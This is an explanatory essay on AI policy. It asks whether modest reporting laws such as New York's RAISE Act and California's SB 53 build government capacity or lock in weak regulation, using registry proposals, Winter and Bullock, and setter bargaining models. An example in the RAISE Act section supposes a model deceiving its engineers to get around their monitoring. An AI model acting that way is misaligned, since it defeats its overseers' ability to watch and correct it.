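# Do modest AI reporting laws prepare the way for stronger ones or block them?

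## The measures and the dispute

AI reporting laws require companies that build advanced AI to disclose facts about their models and safety practices to a government body or the public. California and New York enacted such laws in 2025, and the European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties. The United States also had a federal reporting duty from 2023 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. These laws are modest because they require disclosure but let the company decide whether to train or release a model. A stronger law would limit that choice, for example by requiring a licence before release, making independent safety tests compulsory, or letting officials halt a dangerous model.

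Many people want governments to be able to act against catastrophic risk from AI, meaning the risk of mass death or comparable damage, for example through AI-aided weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control of AI. They disagree about whether modest laws help governments gain that ability. Some think a government learns to handle AI by collecting information about it, and will need that experience when it has to do more. Others think a modest law settles what AI legislation looks like and uses up the political will for anything stronger.

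### What the laws ask for

A registry is an official list on which developers must enter their models or systems, with specified facts about each. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, argued that a simple registration process is the first step to understanding large models. *AI Model Registries* (2024), a proposal also involving Cuéllar and O'Reilly, describes a central national database of frontier models, the most capable ones, as a foundation for later governance.

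Other measures require more than an entry on a list. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) distinguishes reporting duties, which require a company to give information to a government body, from transparency duties, which require it to publish information. Publication lets academics, civil society groups and other companies check the material. Confidential reports can be more detailed because they do not expose trade secrets or help an attacker.

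Reporting and transparency duties fix in advance what a company must disclose, while an information-gathering power lets officials ask questions that nobody foresaw when the law was written. Article 91 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to demand documents and further information from a provider of general-purpose models. The Commission must state the demand's legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Article 92 also lets the Commission evaluate the model itself, with access through technical interfaces or to source code.

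The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report certain incidents. This kind of limit is called a compute threshold. Suppose such a developer establishes at noon on a Monday that one of its models has deceived its engineers to get around their monitoring. The deception happened outside any test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer then has 72 hours, until noon on Thursday, to report the incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The report must include four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally at the time. The public cannot obtain the report through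 a records request, but the office may share it with other government bodies. The California Legislature's transparency law, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), requires the same four items within 15 days.

The RAISE Act also contains most of the other measures. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must file a statement of their names, addresses, main owners and contacts, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the office's costs. The office publishes a list of the developers that have filed, which serves as a small registry. These developers must also publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, and every three months they must send the office a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from their internal use of models.

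Filing the statement is a condition of operating in New York, so the registry looks like a licensing system, but the act sets no safety test for models to pass. Large developers write their own frameworks. If a developer breaks its framework, the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

### Why groups with different aims support them

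A consensus measure is an AI policy that groups with different aims can all support. Information measures qualify because almost everyone concerned about AI lacks facts they need. Ethics groups want evidence of harm to the public. Security officials want to know what models can do in war. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) justified a federal reporting rule by the need to assess capabilities relevant to defence. People concerned with catastrophic risk want early warning.

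The burden on the largest companies is small. Winter and Bullock estimate that the federal rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. None of those companies objected to the basic idea in public comments, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the details. New York's legislators also found that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. A transparency law mostly requires those developers to continue what they already do, and it holds less forthcoming rivals to the same standard.

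The agreement extends to people with opposed views of AI's future. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will radically transform the world within about a decade, while *AI as Normal Technology* predicts gradual change like that brought by electricity. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay by both teams published in Asterisk in November 2025, supports compulsory transparency about safety measures, regular independent audits, and more expertise inside government to track the industry.

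Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, had recommended this kind of cooperation to scholars divided between near-term and long-term concerns about AI. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people back the same policy while setting aside their disagreement about the reasons for it. They also warned that nobody knows where such an agreement ends, so it may collapse when a new question arises. A group that settles early on one policy may also cut short a discussion that would have led everyone to prefer a different one.

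### What each side predicts

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides, which includes its staff, expertise, data, procedures and legal authority. The capacity claim is that modest information measures build state capacity that can later be aimed at catastrophic risk. Winter and Bullock support this claim by arguing that a government that waits until the danger is obvious will act too late, because recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure channels and designing lawful powers take years. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, call the ability to receive and use reports on AI a new "muscle" that governments must grow. This ability combines information security, technical competence, the resources and authority to respond, and independence.

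If this is right, when two similar governments decide to act against a catastrophic risk, the one that has run a reporting duty for several years should act sooner or make fewer mistakes. It should do so using staff, data or powers that the duty created. This prediction can fail if the duty builds no capacity, for instance because reports go to an office where nobody is qualified to read them. It can also fail if the duty builds capacity but a later law gives the work to a different body that starts from nothing.

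The lock-in claim is that a modest first law fixes the pattern for later laws and makes stronger ones less likely. The claim involves two mechanisms that can operate separately, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

One mechanism is the fixed template, a law whose structure and wording other legislatures copy. If this mechanism is at work, later laws should repeat the first law's definitions, thresholds and limits, even where their sponsors wanted more. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that New York's final text adopted California's thresholds and much of its language, though New York set a far shorter deadline for incident reports. But a legislature can copy a text and then build on it. The prediction fails if later laws regularly add new kinds of duties, such as compulsory audits, or a power to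 stop a release.

The other mechanism is exhausted political will. Once a modest law has passed, legislators may regard the problem as dealt with, voters may relax, and advocates may have used up their influence. Support for stronger bills, and efforts to pass them, should then be lower than they would have been without the law. If support holds steady or rises, the prediction fails. The two mechanisms could operate separately, since a legislature eager to act might still copy a weak template, and one with no template to copy might still lose interest in AI.

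A modest law can block a stronger one only if the stronger one had a chance of passing. Winter and Bullock think that the most sweeping proposals, such as a treaty against frontier development or a moratorium on building data centres, have no realistic prospect in the near future. They also write that regulatory regimes are stickier and more path-dependent than people might expect. They mean this as a warning against adopting strict rules too early, but their opponents can use the same premise to argue that a weak rule could be hard to replace.

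The capacity claim and the lock-in claim can both be true. An office might become expert at reading reports while the legislature refuses to give it more power, and the government would then see a danger but be unable to stop it. Both claims can also be false, because a government may repeal the measure before it has built any capacity or blocked a stronger law. Few staff and little data should then remain, and the prospects of a stronger law should be roughly what they were before. The chance of early repeal depends largely on the measure's legal form.

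### Who can undo a measure

An executive order is a president's written instruction to the federal executive branch. It needs no vote in Congress, but it must rest on powers that the Constitution or an existing statute gives the president. A later president can revoke it by signing another order, as Trump did with the one that created the 2023 reporting duty.

An agency rule is a binding regulation that an agency issues under a statute. A US federal agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then issues a final rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed an AI reporting rule in September 2024 but did not finalize it. A proposed rule binds nobody, and officials can drop it. Undoing a final rule is harder because the agency must usually go through proposal and comment again, unless Congress or a court removes the rule first.

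Once a legislature passes a statute, only another statute can repeal it, although a court can strike it down, so errors are slow to correct. New York's compute threshold is part of the RAISE Act, so changing it takes a new act, but the office that runs the law can consider adding reporting requirements by rule. Winter and Bullock would let agencies define frontier models, because a fixed threshold goes out of date as training becomes cheaper and smaller models become more capable. They accept that agencies answer less directly to voters than legislatures do.

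The capacity claim therefore favours statutes, because an office needs to be secure for years to recruit people and learn its work. But the procedure that makes a statute hard to repeal also makes it hard to strengthen, which is the situation the lock-in claim describes.

State statutes can also lose their force without any vote in the state, because federal law can override them, which is called preemption. Congress can set a floor, which lets states be stricter, or a ceiling, which does not. If Congress required incident reports within 15 days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline only if the federal rule were a floor. States can also override local rules. SB 53 does this to city and county rules from 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

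Congress can also preempt state laws without setting a federal standard. In 2025 it considered a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years and imposed no federal duties in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Winter and Bullock opposed the moratorium partly because Congress passes so few laws, only 27 in 2023, that it would be unlikely to reverse a broad preemption or soon follow it with substantial legislation. A federal ceiling at the level of a modest reporting law would lock in that level by law, even if states still had the political will to go further.

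### What each kind of evidence can establish

Nobody can observe the same country both with and without a modest first law, so different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the dispute. Researchers can use arguments and formal models to identify the conditions under which a modest law would help or block a stronger one, but not to determine how often those conditions hold.

Experiments test political will more directly. A researcher can randomly assign some people to read about a modest measure and then ask everyone whether they want a stronger one, so any difference between the groups comes from what they read. But the participants are usually ordinary citizens who answer within minutes, while a bill's fate depends on legislators, lobbyists and events over several years. Standard polls measure support but not whether an earlier law raised or lowered it.

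The history of first laws in other fields records what legislatures did over decades, a span that experiments do not cover. But a writer can select laws that grew or laws that stalled, and an accident or scandal often came between a first law and its successor, which makes the first law's effect hard to isolate. The revoked federal duty comes from AI itself and can show how quickly a measure can disappear and which staff and skills outlast it. However, it lasted little more than a year, too short to test what a mature reporting system would contribute in a crisis.

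The laws and bills of 2025 and 2026 are the best evidence on templates, since anyone can compare their wording line by line. They are weaker evidence on political will, because legislators may have changed their minds in response to the rapid advance of AI in those years rather than to any earlier law. They offer little evidence on capacity so far. New York's office does not have to produce its first annual report, in which it may recommend changes to the act, until 2028.

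## The argument that reporting duties build capacity for later use

The capacity argument predates all the AI reporting laws. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that governments should measure AI systems continuously instead of convening experts whenever something surprised them. They predicted that without this monitoring, officials would remain unprepared for new systems and respond with hurried, badly informed laws.

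They wanted governments to do the core work themselves, for three reasons. The findings would be more likely to reach policymakers, public servants would gain skills that other departments could draw on, and governments would own datasets and tools they could reuse for other purposes. In one of their examples, researchers outside government built on a dataset and a method of analysis developed by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement body. The researchers' 2018 project, Gender Shades, found that commercial computer vision systems performed inconsistently across genders and skin types.

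Whittlestone and Clark proposed monitoring AI through published research, standard performance tests and products that any customer could buy. They ruled out privileged access to company information and did not propose a reporting duty. Their paper supports the idea that staff and tools built for one purpose can serve another, but it does not show that compulsory reports would produce such staff and tools.

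### From monitoring to a registry

Two years later, Hadfield and colleagues wrote that only the companies knew what they were building and which safety tests they ran, so public sources looked less adequate. They proposed a registry for models slightly more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Developers would confidentially disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure office, perhaps in the Department of Commerce or the Department of Energy. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal. The officials who ran the registry would become a "nucleus" of public expertise, and a licensing system could later build on their work.

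In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) turns that last rule into a way of stopping a model. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new worker has the right to work. If one developer disclosed a dangerous capability that its rivals had not yet tested for, the government could suspend the registration of the affected models, and customers would have to stop using them. This would need technical work, such as a way for a customer's software to check a model's status with each request. Hadfield leaves open whether the check should apply to businesses that download a model and run it on their own machines.

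*AI Model Registries* makes a more cautious version of this argument. It recommends keeping licensing and mandatory standards out of the registry, because tests of AI safety are still immature, and it denies that the registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. But it lists what governments could later build on the registry, including licences, compulsory outside evaluations, limits on who may use the most powerful models and, in extreme cases, pauses in development. A company that fears regulation could fairly read this list as a foot in the door, though these later uses are the registry's main appeal to someone who wants the government to be able to act against catastrophic risk.

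Kolt and colleagues propose that companies disclose details of how they train their models only to government. Companies would report test results, incidents and safeguards to government, independent experts and other developers that also report. Kolt and colleagues also note that a reporting duty can backfire, because a company that must disclose its test results may test less rigorously. They suggest shielding companies from legal liability that arises from what they report.

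### Winter and Bullock's case for starting early

Winter and Bullock give the fullest version of the argument. They propose a strategy they call "radical optionality," in which governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well if they have to. Their argument depends on four assumptions.

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years. They define this as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.
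2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how society can best manage them.
3. A technology with such large civilian and military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions to govern it will take years, so society cannot wait until the technology exists.

They leave the defence of the first assumption to others. They support the third with an analogy to nuclear weapons, which almost nobody thinks private citizens should be free to buy. A reader who accepts the first three assumptions could still prefer to wait, so the case for starting now depends on the fourth.

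Critics of AI regulation provide some support for the fourth assumption. *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, warns that a licensing system would need a dedicated agency, clear eligibility criteria and standards for testing models before release, all of which would take months or years to establish. The brief gives this as a reason for caution about licensing, but it is also a reason to start the slow parts early if there is a fair chance that a government will need them.

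Winter and Bullock add that institutions tend to underestimate exponential growth. For over a decade the International Energy Agency kept predicting that solar growth would level off or fall, while the industry grew roughly 25% a year. At that rate a quantity doubles about every three years, so an agency that needs three years to prepare for a problem will face one twice as large as when it started.

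Starting early also gives officials practice. An agency that first collects information in an emergency will have no experience of analysing or protecting it, and that inexperience will hurt the companies whose secrets it holds. Winter and Bullock think a badly informed government is more likely to overreact, so even companies that dislike regulation have a reason to want competent regulators.

The strategy is "radical" in how much its supporters would spend. Winter and Bullock would fund a measure that had a 5% chance of helping and a 95% chance of wasting the money. The only drawback they take seriously is harm to innovation. They want governments to spend both money and political capital almost without limit. This assumes that governments have plenty of political capital, which contradicts the lock-in claim.

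Winter and Bullock's programme starts with reporting and transparency duties because they are cheap and make later rules better informed. The next step is audits, in which independent or government auditors would check whether a company's policies for dealing with risk are adequate and whether the company follows them. They also want legal protection for employees who report serious dangers to a federal agency, even if the company has broken no law. Finally, they want Congress to give a statutory basis and more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing body in the US Commerce Department.

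But they call recruiting and keeping talented staff the most important factor in building capacity. They want governments to employ more experts than current rules require, perhaps with a reserve of private-sector specialists for emergencies. Britain's AI Security Institute receives roughly ten times as much funding as CAISI, and they consider even the British institute's funding far too low. A reporting duty gives experts something to work on, but it doesn't fund the salaries needed to attract them from AI companies.

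Winter and Bullock also think that reporting duties should be federal, because states generally lack the capacity to protect detailed reports and use them. By the time they wrote, the federal duty was gone, and California and New York had passed laws that send incident reports to state officials. If Winter and Bullock are right about the states, these laws will build less capacity than a federal duty would have. New York partly addresses this problem by requiring large developers to contribute to the costs of its office.

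### From a report to an action

A company's report leads a government to restrain a dangerous model only if several conditions are met. The government must receive the report, and its staff must learn to read such reports and keep them secure. Someone must recognise the danger. A law must give officials the power to act, and they must be willing to use it.

In the earlier example of the New York developer whose model deceived its engineers, the reporting duty helps mainly by requiring the company to tell the state about an incident it might otherwise keep quiet. But the company must first notice the deception and judge that it qualifies. Kolt and colleagues warn that developers may misreport, deliberately or by accident. An office that only reads what companies send will rarely discover what they left out, so it also needs auditors or whistleblowers.

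A reporting duty gives officials real cases to learn from. An official who has read thirty routine reports can more easily spot an unusual one. How much officials learn depends on what the law requires companies to report. New York's incident report covers only four basic items, none of which concerns how the company tests its models. Officials would learn far more about testing from the biosecurity reports that Kolt and colleagues propose, which would explain how a company tested its model, who did the testing and what skills they had. These reports would also state whether the model could, for example, identify the most hazardous and accessible biological agents.

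Reporting duties can also build the capacity to handle dangerous information securely. An office that expects to receive instructions for making a model dangerous must vet its staff, control access and agree rules for sharing the material with other agencies. It could use the same arrangements in an emergency. If a law requires only harmless summaries, the office has little reason to make these arrangements.

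Recognising a danger depends partly on seeing reports from several companies together. Hadfield expects a registry to give officials a view of the whole field, which no single developer has. But the value of comparing reports depends on the quality of the tests behind them, and the science of testing is weak. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that standard tests often miss important capabilities and that test scores are hard to translate into levels of risk. Experienced staff would know about these weaknesses but could not fix them through experience alone.

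An ordinary reporting duty does not give officials the legal power to act. New York can seek penalties from a developer that breaks its own published framework, but the RAISE Act does not let officials halt a model because it is dangerous. Hadfield's registry would give them that power by letting them suspend a registration.

Winter and Bullock deliberately decline to recommend wider emergency powers, and they reassure critics that their measures are not "weighty substantive authorities". They point to the US government's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think officials misused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a company over a contract negotiation. They admit that a government might want exactly those powers in a real emergency. Their programme would therefore help a government use a new power quickly and competently, but a legislature would still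 have to grant it. In the United States this may be the slowest step, given their figures on how few laws Congress passes.

Officials must also be willing to act, possibly against a large company and on uncertain evidence. A reporting duty cannot guarantee that they will be, but they may find it easier to act if the danger is well documented or if their office is independent of both the industry and the government in power.

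### When a report comes too late

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to keep the option of halting frontier AI development altogether. Winter and Bullock think a ban on such development would be bad policy. Yet Barnett also asks for compulsory reporting now, covering AI capabilities, incidents and stocks of AI chips. The argument that reporting builds capacity therefore appeals both to people who hope governments will never need drastic powers and to people who expect they will.

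Barnett thinks reporting is far from sufficient, however. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. A top openly available model takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that a company has deleted every copy. A government that learns of a dangerous model after training may therefore be unable to contain it. To keep the option of stopping training, Barnett wants governments to track AI chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor what chips are doing, and start talks between the United States and China.

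A reporting office could help with some of this, for example by recording where companies keep their chips, but most of it requires different skills and much more intrusive powers. The capacity that a reporting duty builds would therefore be a good start for an agency that audits companies or licenses releases, but only a small part of what a government would need to enforce a halt.

Delay also weakens the reporting duty. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model needs 10^26 operations today, the level at which New York's duty begins, a developer could match it in two years with about a ninth of the computation at the slow end of that range, or less than a three-thousandth at the fast end. Unless someone lowers the threshold, the reports will stop covering models as capable as those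 the law was written for.

### Reports that officials cannot use

In 2020 a presidential order required US federal agencies to publish inventories of their own uses of AI. The government needed information only from itself, yet at most half of the agencies with demonstrable uses of AI published an inventory, according to *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024). Customs and Border Protection at first refused to classify its facial scanning as AI. An earlier attempt to map federal uses of AI had taken about thirty Stanford students more than a year.

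Guha and colleagues argue that disclosure requires more of regulators than it appears to. Companies collect the information, and an agency that knows little about AI can demand everything "relevant", but to get useful information it must know what to ask and have auditors or informants to check the answers. Developers may be unable to answer some questions, because they often cannot predict the effects of their own systems. The criteria for registering a model may also not track how risky it is. Cuéllar co-wrote both this article and the earlier registry proposal, so these doubts do not come only from opponents of the idea.

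Research on other fields suggests that disclosure works only when people can understand the information, act on it and verify it. Financial disclosure may succeed partly because professional analysts interpret company accounts, investors can sell their shares, and shareholders can sue over false statements. A confidential report to an AI office has none of these supports, so if the office does not understand the report or cannot act on it, hardly anyone else will be able to.

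Supporters of reporting duties can reasonably answer part of this objection. The federal inventory failed largely because hundreds of agencies had to decide for themselves what counted as AI. A frontier reporting duty covers a handful of companies and usually starts at a stated amount of computation, which leaves less room to argue about what is covered. An office can also begin with crude questions and improve them as it learns. Guha and colleagues partly concede this when they say that regulators' inexperience does relatively little harm under disclosure rules.

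That answer does not address verification, which takes money and skilled people even if few companies report. It also does not help an office that has no power to act on the reports it receives. The federal inventory suggests that a reporting duty without staff and funding will produce incomplete files and little expertise. The capacity claim is therefore much more plausible for funded reporting duties than for reporting duties in general.

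*Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (2024) warns that badly designed registration and disclosure rules could burden research and create barriers that favour large established companies, without making AI products safe. It recommends more technical research to make current proposals workable, and closer cooperation between researchers and policymakers.

The warning about established companies applies less to laws that cover only the largest developers, as most of New York's requirements do. The warning about missing research is harder to answer. If nobody knows how to test for a dangerous capability, companies cannot report meaningful results and officials cannot learn to interpret them. Hadfield would reply that much of the relevant knowledge is held by companies whose employees must keep it secret, so compulsory disclosure is one way to start the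 research. This is plausible for questions that companies have already studied, but governments would have to fund research on questions that nobody has studied. Winter and Bullock do want governments to subsidise independent evaluators.

### Evidence as a reason to wait

Reporting laws appeal to cautious legislators because they are expected to produce evidence before anyone has to commit to stronger rules. But a legislator who opposes stronger rules can use a reporting duty as an excuse for delay, by voting for it and then saying every year that the reports do not yet justify anything more.

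Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, examine the argument that regulation should wait for more evidence. They quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford research centre, who said there had not been "massive evidence" of AI discrimination. They also cite Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wanted regulators to keep to existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risks, meaning those it adds to the risks of earlier technology. Casper and colleagues object that too high a standard of evidence makes it harder to gather the information that governance needs.

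Their objection supports the case for reporting duties. If companies hold most of the evidence, it makes little sense to demand proof of danger before requiring them to share that evidence. This justifies passing a reporting law, but it does not prevent legislators from later using the law as an excuse not to do more. *AI Model Registries* shows how easily that could happen. It says governments should design further measures only when evidence demonstrates a clear need, but not how much evidence would be enough or who would decide.

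A legislature could decide in advance when reports should lead to a stronger duty. Winter and Bullock recommend "if-then commitments", rules that take effect only when a stated condition is met. For example, a reporting law might require a company to pass an independent audit before releasing a model if the company's tests show that the model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon. The audit requirement would then take effect without another vote.

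Conditions that trigger stronger rules are hard to write. Barnett argues that there are no clear points of no return and that governments may recognise a threshold only after passing it. A rough condition could take effect too early or too late, but it would still have an advantage over an open promise to review the evidence, under which people who prefer delay can always ask for another year of reports. None of the texts that argue for reporting treats such a condition as an essential part of a first law, although doing so would strengthen the claim that reporting builds capacity for later use.

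### Whether a modest law can grow

Winter and Bullock warn against strict early rules because regulation is hard to change once adopted, and they support the warning with examples. Their main example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. They make a similar point about SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have covered only models costing over $100 million to train. They conclude that legislatures should wait before prescribing safety measures and should let agencies update key definitions.

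These rules misjudged where a technology was going. A reporting law can also fail by describing the technology correctly but giving the government too little power over it. An agency with delegated authority can change a definition and perhaps add questions to a form, but it normally cannot give itself the power to stop a release. Flexible definitions therefore solve only part of the problem. Winter and Bullock also do not explain why a weak reporting law would be easier to replace than a strict one.

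They advise readers who want much stricter rules to support these modest measures while continuing to campaign for more. This is good advice if passing a modest law barely changes the chances of a stronger one. Invented numbers can illustrate how much that condition matters. Suppose a government has a 20% chance of recognising a dangerous model in time without a reporting duty, and a 60% chance with one. Suppose also that a government that recognises the danger has a 50% chance of holding a suitable power and using it. The duty then raises the overall chance of effective action from 10% to 30%.

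Suppose that passing the modest law makes legislators less willing to grant stronger powers, so the chance of a usable power falls from 50% to 15%. The overall chance becomes 9%, slightly worse than with no duty at all. A duty that triples a government's chance of seeing a danger is worth having unless it cuts the chance of a usable power to less than a third of its previous level. The two chances also affect each other. Officials who can document a danger have a better case for new powers, and a legislature that doesn't intend to grant those powers has little reason to pay for experts.

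## The argument that a modest first law blocks a stronger one

People who disagree about much else support the lock-in claim. Some of them worry about the power of technology companies. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, a research group, made the claim out of this concern in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, written while Congress was debating the moratorium on state AI laws. They argued that weak regulation can do as much harm as none because it legitimises what the industry already does. They feared a federal statute that would require basic disclosures and then stop states from demanding more.

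They cited Washington State as a precedent, where lawmakers responded to calls to ban police use of facial recognition by passing a Microsoft-backed law that made audits optional. They still call disclosure necessary and urgent, and much of their objection is to the federal ceiling. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) adds in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that federal laws are slow to update, so Congress could lock in a standard that falls behind the technology.

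Groups that want to halt frontier AI development have a different complaint, which is that modest laws are inadequate, not that they block stronger ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, wrote in its 2024 communications strategy that most laws meant to keep humanity alive would probably be "ground down into ineffective compromises." MIRI also asked for an intermediate step, an "off-switch", which is the option to halt later that Barnett wants governments to keep.

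Michael Dickens (2026) states the lock-in claim more directly in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, but does not endorse it. Dickens wants a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, and worries about "regulation fatigue", in which politicians who have passed some rules see no need for more. Dickens found the evidence inconclusive and still welcomes weak laws, but prefers to campaign for strong ones.

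Even if nobody copied a modest law and everybody stayed interested, it could still block a stronger one through bargaining, because it makes the status quo more tolerable to the legislators whose votes a stronger bill needs.

### Copying and sunk costs

A process is path-dependent if its early steps make it progressively harder to change direction. The political scientist Paul Pierson gave an influential account of this in a 2000 article, *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*. He illustrates it with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red rises from one half to two thirds, and after a second red it rises to three quarters. Chance therefore affects the final mix of colours far more in the early draws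 than in later ones.

Pierson drew on economics for four reasons why institutions can behave like the urn. Setting them up is expensive, people get better at using them, each user gains when others use the same ones, and people back whichever ones they expect to win. All four apply to AI laws. A company that has organised its reporting around California's definitions has paid for the forms, the training and the legal advice. Its lawyers know the law, and they save work if the next state uses the same terms. New York's adoption of California's thresholds fits this pattern.

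These costs make a law's form harder to change than its strictness. Replacing the compute threshold with a different test would force every company and office to start again. Adding an audit for companies that the law already covers would not, and the existing definitions would make the audit rule easier to write. Path dependence therefore predicts that later laws will look like the first one, but they will be equally weak only if the first law's structure has no place for a stronger duty. A licensing law, for example, needs safety standards set by officials, and a law built around frameworks that companies write doesn't supply any.

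Entrenched policies can also change suddenly. *Process Sequencing Policy Dynamics* (2009) describes strong evidence from many policy fields for "punctuated equilibrium", long stable periods broken by bursts of change. Most explanations attribute these bursts to outside shocks. A template could therefore last for years and then collapse after an accident, but if the first serious AI accident is a catastrophe, that would be too late to prevent it.

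### Bargaining from a changed starting point

The bargaining mechanism comes from research on school budgets. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modelled a school official who wants the largest possible budget and makes voters a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the voters refuse, spending reverts to a fallback that the official cannot change, such as last year's budget or nothing at all. The worse the fallback is for voters, the larger the budget the official can get. If the fallback is zero, voters will accept a budget much larger than they want, because the alternative is to have no schools. Romer and Rosenthal showed that most voters may be better off if the official can levy some tax without their consent, because refusing the offer would then no longer leave the schools with nothing.

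If a new AI bill fails, the existing law stays in force. Suppose strictness runs from 0 (no law) to 100 (a complete halt). The pivotal voter, the legislator whose vote decides whether a bill passes, prefers 40 and will accept any bill that is no farther from 40 than current law is. A proposer who controls which bill comes to a vote wants 90. These numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism.

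With no law, regulation is 40 points below the pivotal voter's preferred level of 40, so the voter accepts anything up to 80. The proposer offers 80 and it passes. If the legislature has already passed a reporting law at 30, regulation is only 10 points below the preferred level, so the voter rejects anything above 50. The modest law has lowered the strictest level that can pass from 80 to 50, although nobody has copied anything, lost interest or changed their mind.

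If the pivotal voter prefers strictness v and current law is at s, below v, the strictest bill that can pass is 2v − s, which is as far above v as current law is below it. If there was no law before, a first law at f lowers that limit from 2v to 2v − f. Each point of strictness in the first law therefore lowers the limit on the next law by one point.

The first law may also change what the pivotal voter wants, for example by revealing a danger. If it raises the voter's preferred level by d, the new limit is 2(v + d) − f, which is at least the original 2v when d is at least f/2. After a first law at 30, the voter's preferred level must rise by 15, from 40 to 55, before the proposer can get 80 again. This threshold assumes that the proposer wants at least 2v, the most the pivotal voter would have accepted with no law. A proposer who wants less than that loses less, and one who wanted only 45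 could still get it after a first law at 30.

Opinion can also shift for reasons unrelated to the first law, such as an accident. The table shows the result for several levels of the pivotal voter's preference, assuming the proposer never asks for more than 90.

| Strictness the pivotal voter prefers | Strictest law the proposer can pass with no earlier law | Strictest law the proposer can pass after a first law at 30 |
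|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 | 50 |
| 50 | 90 | 70 |
| 55 | 90 | 80 |
| 60 | 90 | 90 |

If an accident would raise the pivotal voter's preference to 60 with or without the earlier law, the earlier law makes no difference. So someone who expects a large shock to public opinion has less reason to fear lock-in than someone who expects concern to grow slowly.

In this model, the weakest laws also block the least. A simple registry at 5 would lower the limit only from 80 to 75, while a first law at 40 would fully satisfy the pivotal voter and rule out anything stricter. The greater concern under this mechanism is therefore a law that does just enough to satisfy the legislators in the middle, whereas critics usually complain that reporting laws do too little.

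Oregon's school budget votes provide a real-world test of this mechanism. Before 1987, districts often faced a fallback of zero or very low spending if voters rejected a budget. From 1987 to 1990, the state guaranteed them at least the previous year's budget in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this guarantee sharply limited school officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. The mechanism can therefore work in practice, at least where one official proposes one number and the public votes on it.

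AI legislation fits these conditions much less well. Romer and Rosenthal considered a single vote, assumed that the proposer knows what every voter wants, and left out vote trading. Rosenthal later wrote in *The Setter Model* (2012) that the model places "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. Its most important restriction is the proposer's monopoly. If other legislators can freely amend the bill, it will end at the pivotal voter's preferred 40 whether current law stands at 0 or at 30. The first law then does not set back the advocates of strict rules, because they could never have passed 80.

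The strictness of an AI bill also has several dimensions. A bill can cover audits, whistleblowers, liability, security and the rights of states, and legislators can disagree about each. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) studied a proposer who can make a series of proposals, adapting each to what has already passed. They proved that in policy spaces with enough variety, the proposer gets their preferred outcome whatever the initial law, even though voters anticipate later proposals. If a legislature works this way, a modest first law does not block a stronger one, and whether a stronger one passes depends on whether the person who controls the agenda wants it.

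### Offering a little to prevent more

*Dynamics of Policymaking* (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2017) extends Romer and Rosenthal's model to two votes with an election between them. The election may replace the proposer, the pivotal voter or both, and whatever passes in the first vote stays in force until the second. A reformer who expects a friendlier legislature may refuse a modest reform now, because it would leave the next pivotal voter less dissatisfied with existing law and so less willing to accept a stronger one. An opponent of reform who expects the same election result may pass a modest reform now to prevent a larger one later.

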